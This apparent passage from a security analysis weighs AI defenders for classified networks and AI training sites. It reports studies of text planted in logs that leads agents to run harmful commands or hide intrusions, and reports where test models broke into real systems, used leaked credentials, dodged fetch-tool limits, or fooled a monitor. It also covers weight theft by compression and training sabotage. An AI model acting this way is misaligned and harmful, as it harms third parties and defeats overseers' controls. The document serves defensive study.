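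More data can also make an AI agent less likely to find planted text. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked AI agents through the logs of a test social network and a test online shop. The attacks succeeded in 97 percent of trials on the social network and 92 percent on the shop. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the shop having more records that an attacker couldn't alter, which made its agents less likely to come across the planted text.

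### Getting a defender to do harm

Shah tested an AI agent that diagnoses faults in cloud systems and can run commands to fix them. Of 42 test records, 32 contained a harmful command, often presented as repair advice, and the other 10 were harmless. Eight models read each record five times in April 2026. The test software recorded the models' commands without running them.

| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Ran the planted command after an instruction not to act |
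|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, and it noticed the attack in 72 percent of trials. But it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4 percent of trials with planted text and in none with harmless logs, so the planted text apparently still influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs (18 percent) as on logs with planted text, so much of the risk from that model didn't depend on an attacker.

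Telling the models to report their findings without fixing anything stopped nearly all the attacks, except on Llama. Commercial filters did much worse. Shah found that Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts when they appeared without the surrounding log entries.

Pasquini and colleagues automated the whole attack and named it AIOpsDoom. Their software finds the pages and forms on a website that an outsider can reach and sends them faulty requests. The resulting error logs contain a believable but false diagnosis and a suggested repair that would weaken the system, such as going back to an old program with a known flaw. The large number of errors also triggers the alert that starts the AI agent.

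When given a false diagnosis, the agents adopted the attacker's repair in 90 percent of 180 trials, with a rate of 96 percent for GPT-4o and 84 percent for the newer GPT-4.1. When Pasquini and colleagues instead used ten standard prompt injections, which try to override the agent's instructions, every attempt failed, and the agent identified more than half of them as malicious.

A human reviewer might also miss the false diagnosis, because agents often added true details from their own investigation, such as the exact server software version, that made the attacker's explanation more convincing.

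The team's defense, AIOpsShield, replaces text that an outsider could have written with a label such as "User#12" before the agent reads it. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell when a username appears in two places. Compartments can match accounts in a similar way, by comparing tokens. None of the attacks worked against an agent with this defense.

AIOpsShield would probably protect a classified network less well. It covers only the places where its owner expects outsiders' text to appear, and an intruder inside the network can write in many others. It also relies on engineers usually being able to fix a broken server without reading what visitors typed, whereas a defender hunting for intruders often needs to read exactly what the intruders typed.

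Another defense lets the model read the planted text but checks each action before it takes effect. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on network management tasks, with these results over 240 attacks:

| Defense | Attacks that led to an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% |
| Review by a second AI call | 10% |
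| Ban on all configuration changes | 5% |
| Check against a separate approval record | 0% |

The ban also blocked every legitimate change. The check allowed a change only if the approval record named the same device, tool and settings, and it let all the legitimate changes through. The check works only if the attacker can't edit that record. In the three-building example, the intruder had an administrator's account, so the program would have to keep its approvals where that account couldn't edit them.

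Nobody can approve a response to a particular break-in before it happens, so a program would need standing rules, such as letting the defender lock one account at a time but never a security officer's.

### Getting a defender to overlook an intrusion

An intruder can use planted text to stay hidden even if the defender has no power to act. Pandey and Bhujang asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that had no tools in this test, to label attack records, summarize them or recommend a response.

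A false note claiming to come from a senior colleague made the model label 68 percent of the malicious records harmless. Marking log text as untrusted data cut this to 15 percent. Summaries were easier to corrupt. Text that imitated the end of a record and then gave a verdict corrupted them 96 percent of the time, and 38 percent of the time when Pandey and Bhujang restricted the form of the answer. The corrupted summaries usually left out the attack or played it down without calling it harmless, so software that checked only for false "harmless" labels would have missed them.

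Karanjai and colleagues ran a larger test with 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained attacks. The attacks were designed to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information, or take over the model's output. They succeeded 83.4 percent of the time on average across three commercial models. Combining input filters, stricter instructions and output checks cut successful attacks by 90.4 percent, but 8.4 percent of attacks still succeeded.

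Nakajima tested agents that use Velociraptor, a tool for collecting evidence from computers after a break-in. The planted text told the agent to report that it had found no threat. In 800 trials, the success rate depended heavily on how the analyst worded the request:

| Analyst's request | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed report format | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
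| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

The fixed format required reasons and a list of notable tasks, which may have made the evidence harder to ignore. But the planted instruction was to write a sentence that didn't fit this format. An intruder who knew the format could ask for an empty report in the correct format, which might work more often. Soldiers' questions to the Army's NimbusAI may be closer to Nakajima's casual requests than to the fixed format.

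Hiding an intrusion is harder in one respect than triggering a harmful action. A single success is enough to cause an action, but an intruder who wants to stay hidden has to disguise every trace the defender might notice. If six records would each reveal the intruder, and planted text hides each with a 68 percent chance, all six stay hidden only about 10 percent of the time. At 15 percent per record, the chance is about 1 in 88,000. (This assumes that the defender judges each record separately.)

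A defender that writes one summary of all six records loses that protection, because one planted text may corrupt the whole summary. This matters for network-wide visibility because its main benefit comes from considering weak signs together. A program could reduce the risk by leaving simple comparisons to ordinary software. In the three-building example, a short script could have detected one account running commands in three buildings within two minutes, and it would not have followed instructions in a log to ignore that match.

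### How well the results apply to newer models

Newer models have superseded most of those in these experiments, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models. The three models in *NetInjectBench* were old and had only seven or eight billion parameters. The two Claude models did best in *LogJack*, and Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5. The highest success rates above therefore probably overstate the risk with the best current models.

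Which attacks work changes as the models change. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier research results, and it predicted that direct orders to ignore previous instructions would hide 92 percent of attacks. The real model ignored every such order when labeling records, but it accepted many of the false notes from colleagues. A method the researchers didn't try might still mislead a defender that resists all the attacks in these papers.

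Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none of the planted commands in 160 trials, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent. At that rate, an intruder who planted 100 different texts would have about a 90 percent chance that at least one worked, if the attempts were independent. But each failed attempt would give the defender a chance to notice the intruder.

A classified program may not be able to use the newest models. Nakajima preferred models that anyone can download because forensic data is sensitive and investigators may have to work offline. A program that has to approve each model before installing it may also keep using old ones for a long time.

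### What removing response authority gains

Nakajima's agent initially had administrator powers. Planted text led it to run the attacker's program with those powers, break into a connected machine and send data to an outside server. Giving the agent a more restricted investigator role prevented these actions, but planted text could still hide evidence or make the agent report a legitimate Windows task as malicious.

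Removing response authority therefore prevents the most direct damage. It is also more reliable than telling the model not to act, since Llama still ran 30 percent of the planted commands after that instruction. But people act on what a read-only defender reports. In the three-building example, a misled defender could tell the security officers that the backups were routine, or accuse an honest administrator in C and lead them to lock the wrong account. The officers would have little time to check, with only twelve minutes before the first archive left.

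A read-only defender can also leak secrets if it can send messages to places the attacker can read. One-way links and information-flow labels reduce this risk, but they don't ensure that the defender's reports are accurate.

The earlier model of fifty compartments gives a rough idea of how much the remaining risk matters. In that model, the network-wide defender was worth having if attackers captured it in fewer than 3 percent of years. Suppose every intruder plants text, and it defeats a certain share of the detections that would otherwise have succeeded. The table borrows two of the success rates above:

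| Share of detections defeated | Threshold if both designs are vulnerable | Threshold if only the network-wide AI is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 3% |
| 8.4% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 38% | 1.9% | Never worth having |

The last column applies if the separate defenders are simpler programs that planted text can't influence. If they run the same AI model as the network-wide defender, text that fools one will probably fool the others, and the disadvantage of the wide view is much smaller. The intruder would still have to plant the text in every compartment where it needed to hide.

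### AI models as insiders

Employees can harm a classified program without any outsider misleading them, and an AI model might do the same. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., June 2026), a memorandum from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that the US government should treat AI models on classified networks as an insider risk.

Official definitions of insider risk require authorized access and actions that damage national security, even if the insider means no harm. The memorandum argues that AI models meet both conditions. The Pentagon now runs AI models on classified networks, and the NSA reportedly uses limited-release models to look for exploitable flaws. In experiments, models have sabotaged work, lied about their actions, and secretly tried to gain access to restricted tools.

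Pistillo and colleagues argue that existing programs don't adequately cover this risk because most of their rules define an insider as a person. They want agencies to test models in the settings where they will work, monitor them continuously, and decide in advance what behavior should lead to a model losing access. They acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in a test designed to provoke it won't necessarily do so in real use.

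Agencies already have to monitor activity on classified networks, so they could close part of this gap fairly easily by logging everything an AI defender does. Deciding who should review those logs would be harder, because finding suspicious activity in logs is the defender's own job. The reviewing staff or system should be separate from the defender, as some insider threat programs are separate from the administrators they monitor.

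The memorandum also calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, which seems too strong. A foreign intelligence service can't threaten a model's family or pay its debts. But every copy of a model shares the same flaws, so fifty defenders running one model are less independent than fifty employees. Investigators can also rerun a model from just before it misbehaved and change the evidence it sees, which they can't do with a person.

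### Models that attacked real systems during tests

Anthropic reran its models in this way after several of them broke into real systems during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July, and Anthropic reported a fourth in September. In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products.

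- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the test covered it.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realized they were real. In most reruns, it carried on.
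- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first said that the models had mistaken the internet for part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased toward that belief because the belief let them continue the task. When Anthropic edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done.

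In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Newer models did better but still took such actions often, in 31 percent of runs for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates don't predict behavior in ordinary use, because the test was designed to provoke harmful actions. The newer models acted harmfully only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

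In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined a similar case at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations.

Anthropic had also found less severe behavior in its own tests and internal use. According to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude had:

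- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- reached data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone near the scene. Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

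### What fixed permissions would prevent

Unlike these models, an AI defender on a classified network would be looking for intruders and would have no internet connection. Anthropic believes the four break-ins wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But the isolation failed because of a configuration error, and a network of fifty compartments has many more settings that someone could get wrong.

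The link-shortening case, in which Claude found another service that got around the fetch tool's limits, is probably closest to what a defender might do. Suppose a defender wants to check A's maintenance calendar to clear up an alarm, but the system refuses. A copy of the calendar might be in a backup folder or an administrator's email, and a persistent model might look there. Permissions can stop this if the machines holding those records check every request, but not if the limits exist only in the defender's instructions or in one of its tools.

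A defender might also use someone else's permissions. Logs sometimes contain passwords, as Cursor's records of its coding agents did. Mythos 5 used leaked credentials during its incident, and Anthropic had previously seen another model, Claude Mythos Preview, search a computer's running processes for users' credentials. A program could make stolen passwords much less useful by running the defender on a machine that receives logs and sends reports but can't connect to anything else.

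Permissions can't prevent biased reasoning. Anthropic found milder forms of it in roughly 2 to 4 percent of training episodes for recent models. In some of these episodes, the model couldn't explain why a test had failed and dismissed the failure as an unrelated glitch. A read-only defender could make the same kind of mistake by assuming that an unexplained backup is routine maintenance.

A second AI system could check the defender's work, but the defender's reasoning might mislead it too. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated and flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. But in the case of the internal research model, the monitor detected the attack only when the model's reasoning acknowledged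 the harm, so hiding the reasoning would have been a mistake. A program that uses one AI to audit another should therefore run the audit twice, once with the defender's reasoning and once without it.

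## What this means for an AI training site built to resist hostile states

The most valuable secret at an AI training site is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are stored in a few very large files. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Most secrets in ordinary compartments are documents small enough to carry out on a drive or send in seconds. A site's designers can use the weights' size to make them harder to steal.

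*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that does this. It is a first draft, version 0.1, from the SL5 Task Force, a group of security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that the research organization RAND defined in 2024. A site at that level could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

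The leading companies are well short of that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) puts Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of five. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate AI research, the stage the draft is mainly meant for.

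### What a defender could see inside

The site's network has no connection to any outside network, though encrypted lines may link buildings in different cities. The network contains Weight Enclaves, which are smaller networks for the machines that train, run or study the protected models. Each enclave stays in one facility, and no network directly connects two enclaves. Experiments designed by AI models run in the wider network, outside the enclaves.

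An AI defender would have to run on the site's own machines. It could learn about attacks elsewhere only from material that had passed through a staging area, where the site screens for hostile text and code in anything an AI model might read. That screening is designed to catch malware samples and descriptions of new attacks, so it could hold back much of what the defender needs to study.

Inside an enclave, only tested and cryptographically signed programs may run, and nobody may write and run code interactively. This denies an intruder many of the built-in tools they would otherwise misuse, and an attempt to run an unsigned program is a clear warning sign. But the defender has to follow the same rules. Its log collectors need testing and signing, and it can't write and run a short script during an investigation, as AI agents often do. It would have to use queries approved in advance.

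It is unclear whether new detection rules count as code under the draft. If they don't, a faulty set could go in without review and crash the enclave's machines, much as a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers in 2024. If they do, the defender may have to wait for a review while an attack is under way.

Encryption further limits what defenders can see. The chips that train a model, called accelerators, sit in servers called hosts. In the draft's design, data reaches the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator decrypts it in memory the host can't read, and encrypts the results before the host can access them. Someone who stole an administrator's account on the host would not get the model's weights. A monitoring program on the host could record which job started, how much data moved and how hot the chips ran, but it couldn't read the training data.

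The defender may not lose much by this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the networks linking accelerators have no points where a tool could inspect traffic, and that ordinary monitoring methods may not handle the volume. Current chips also fall short of the draft's design. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, still rely on the host's processor for some of this protection.

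The draft also requires dual authorization, where two people must approve certain commands. For operations on weights, at least one of them must come from the most heavily vetted staff. The site decides which other commands need two people. If pausing a training run is one of them, the defender can't stop a run on its own, no matter how strong its evidence. If it isn't, and the defender has the authority to pause runs, an attacker who takes control of the defender can halt the most expensive computation at the site.

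### Stealing weights through a capped connection

The draft also calls for hardware that limits how much data can leave an enclave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. Like a boundary between compartments, the cap works even if nobody notices the intruder.

Thiergart and colleagues don't set a figure for the cap, so the numbers here are hypothetical. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 TB. With a cap of 10 GB a day, stealing it would take 400 days.

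A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a small model about 16-fold with little loss of ability. Their method is too destructive for normal use because the model needs further training afterward, but a thief can do that training after the theft. They think 100-fold compression may be possible for larger models. That figure is less certain because it rests partly on how closely compressed weights matched the originals, not on tests of a large model after further training.

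The defender's telemetry has to fit under the same cap. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) reports 20 to 100 MB of compressed telemetry per server per day on one academic AI cluster. An enclave with 1,000 such servers would produce 20 to 100 GB a day.

| Daily cap | Time to steal 4 TB | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold | Telemetry as a multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
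| 100 GB | 40 days | 2.5 days | 10 hours | 0.2 to 1 |
| 10 GB | 400 days | 25 days | 4 days | 2 to 10 |
| 1 GB | 11 years | 250 days | 40 days | 20 to 100 |
| 100 MB | 110 years | 7 years | 400 days | 200 to 1,000 |

A cap loose enough for all the telemetry would let a thief take the compressed weights in under three days. A cap tight enough to keep a thief from taking the weights within a year, even if they were compressed 100-fold, would have room for at most half a percent of the telemetry. The real mismatch is probably worse, because the cluster's records mostly covered how hard the machines were working, and a defender would also want records of logins, file access and programs started. Power and temperature readings alone from the supercomputer Summit took up 8.5 TB a year, or about 23 GB a day, according to *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing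 Infrastructures* (2026).

The times in the table are the fastest possible. A thief who used the whole cap would crowd out the enclave's legitimate output, and someone would probably notice within hours. A thief limited to a tenth of the cap would need ten times as long.

Most of the analysis therefore has to happen inside the enclave, with only small results coming out. A thousand 200-byte alerts would use 0.2 percent of even the 100 MB cap. Tokens for matching accounts across enclaves would also fit. If each server produced 1,000 events a day worth comparing, the 32-byte tokens would total 32 MB. The logs for a central store outside the enclave wouldn't fit.

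The draft allows larger transfers on encrypted drives, so a site could send its logs out that way. But a drive big enough for 100 GB of logs could also hold the whole model at 100-fold compression, so someone would have to check the drive's contents before it left the site. The logs would also arrive hours or days late.

A continuous log feed would also conflict with a recommendation in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) that a server running a model send out messages only in answer to outside requests. The feed would need an exception, and an intruder who controlled the log collector could hide pieces of the weights in the logs.

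Caps on outgoing data can also help defenders. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes preliminary caps that the company introduced around the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Setting them up forced Anthropic to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its detection and response.

A cap on data leaving an enclave doesn't protect small secrets. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a valuable training method may be only a couple of lines of code. Even at 100 MB a day, a 100-kilobyte file could leave an enclave in under two minutes. The site would have to rely on its outer isolation and its staff to keep such a file from going further.

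### Sabotaging a training run

A cap on outgoing data doesn't protect against sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out. In the same talk, Thiergart argued that sabotage becomes more tempting once rival states have models of similar quality. If AI is by then speeding up its own development, a project that loses a few weeks might never catch up. Nobody knows whether progress will be that fast, but rivals in a slower race would still have a reason to make each other's models worse. The damage could be gradual. For example, a sabotaged model could perform slightly below expectations and waste months of computing.

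The draft includes some protection against this. Screening is supposed to catch poisoned training data, which is written to teach a model something harmful, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Signing keeps unapproved code out of the enclaves, but it doesn't help if a reviewer approves a harmful change. The altered Orion updates also carried a genuine signature.

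Sabotage is especially easy to disguise as a hardware fault. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) describe attacks that corrupt a GPU's memory and make a model much less accurate. They also warn that defective chips sometimes return wrong answers without reporting an error. At the largest sites, hardware fails daily or even hourly, so a deliberate fault would be one among many.

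Several teams might each hold one sign of sabotage:

| Team | What it might notice | Likely innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One source supplies more documents than usual | New material arrived |
| Code | A signed change alters the order of the training data | Someone made the program faster |
| Scheduling | Jobs on a few servers restart more often | Those servers are unreliable |
| Hardware | Memory errors rise after a firmware update | The chips are aging |
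| Training | The model's error rate jumps briefly | Training is noisy |

Suppose a site runs 200 test jobs a month, each on eight of its 1,000 servers. Twelve jobs give disappointing results, which the training team considers normal. The hardware team knows that five servers received new firmware on the same night, which is also normal. The scheduling team has records of which servers ran each job but has no reason to review them.

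Combining their records shows that eight of the twelve disappointing jobs used at least one of the five servers. If the site assigned servers at random, a given job would have about a 4 percent chance of using one of them, and a match this strong would have about a 1 in 400 million chance of happening by accident. Even a defender that tried a million ways of grouping the servers would rarely find one by luck. (Real schedulers don't assign servers at random. If one badly designed project always ran on those five, it could produce the same pattern.)

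This comparison needs only job numbers, server numbers, firmware dates and a flag on each disappointing result. Supercomputer operators already keep most of these records, though not always together. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) used three separate datasets from the supercomputer Polaris: details of each job, a list of the machines that ran it, and readings from the GPUs.

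Brief faults would be harder to catch because detailed monitoring slows training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run on about 6,000 GPUs, where collecting the model's health metrics initially added about 15 seconds to a step. Collecting them every 100 steps kept the average delay low. A redesigned system cut the delay to about one second, so the team could collect them every 10 steps. A fault lasting five steps would have a 5 percent chance of coinciding with a measurement on the first schedule and a 50 percent chance on the second.

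### Which position handles sabotage best

Closed compartments protect better against theft of weights than against sabotage. The cap limits even an undetected theft, but nothing comparable limits undetected sabotage. The nearest equivalent is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training. A site can return to a checkpoint from before the sabotage, but only if it knows when the sabotage began and still has a copy that old. If an attacker started 30 days ago and the site keeps checkpoints for only 14 days, every copy is suspect. Each checkpoint is also a complete copy of the model, so keeping more of them gives a thief more to steal.

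Full visibility would help most with poisoned data. Documents that teach a model to write flawed code whenever its input contains a certain phrase might have ordinary names, sizes and sources. To find them, a defender would probably have to read the documents and study the model's behavior.

But such a defender would also learn how the site trains its models. Even the telemetry is sensitive. The Beam team's metrics, for example, included how evenly work was spread among the model's "experts", or specialized parts, which reveals something about its design. An attacker who captured the defender could extract small secrets like these through almost any cap.

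Letting the defender respond to threats would be riskier still. Servers contain management controllers that can restart them or change their firmware, even when the main operating system is off. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an attacker who takes over the management systems could spread damage across a whole cluster. If the defender controlled these systems, a saboteur who compromised it could use them to cause the faults the defender was supposed to find.

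Partial visibility probably handles sabotage best. One defender could compare identifiers, times and error counts from all five teams, then get temporary access to particular code or documents when a pattern appeared. Gradual sabotage leaves time for people to approve that access, so the argument for responding at machine speed is weaker than for theft through a fast connection. A separate system could read the training data before it enters an enclave, without access to the weights or the management controllers.

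This judgment is based on reasoning and has not been tested. If attackers mostly poison data in ways that leave no trace in the records, a defender that starts with identifiers will rarely know which documents to open.

### What the two drafts leave open

The SL5 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as additions to NIST's general catalog of security controls, and they added nothing to the sections on audit logs and incident response. NIST's existing controls in those sections would still apply, but the draft doesn't specify who may read an enclave's logs or whether one defender may combine logs from several enclaves. It also leaves open whether encrypted long-distance links can be made safe enough and whether suitable chips will be ready in time.

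Thiergart has said that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity and isolates the weights, but it doesn't divide researchers into fifty closed groups. A state-backed project might choose stricter divisions, which would spread the signs of sabotage even more widely.

The draft treats AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the site as a kind of insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues expect defenses against foreign states to help against these models too, and a cap on outbound data slows a model's escape as much as a spy's theft. They leave measures specific to misaligned AI to later versions of the draft.

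That omission affects the choice of defender. If the site's most capable model guarded its own training, it could overlook sabotage it had carried out itself. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests an arrangement in which the most capable models only answer short questions from a weaker one. A weaker, independently trained defender could then get help with a difficult log without handing over the investigation, though one false "no" from the stronger model might hide an attack.

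Guo and Tomlinson emphasize monitoring much more. They describe logging and detection across the whole AI system, often run from a single security operations center, and treat limits on incoming and outgoing data as an option for some high-security sites. They also recommend confidential computing, which hides data from a data center's own operators while the chips process it. They don't explain how the operations center would look for poisoned data or stolen weights in memory it can't read.

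A site would need parts of both their draft and the SL5 draft. Their draft covers faulty chips and management controllers more fully, and it also counts AI agents as insiders. It leaves the physical site, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to other work, whereas the SL5 draft has detailed requirements for buildings, suppliers and staff.

Neither draft binds a classified project. The SL5 standard is voluntary, and NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems only if the officials responsible for those systems approve. The detailed rules for such a site would come largely from the Committee on National Security Systems.
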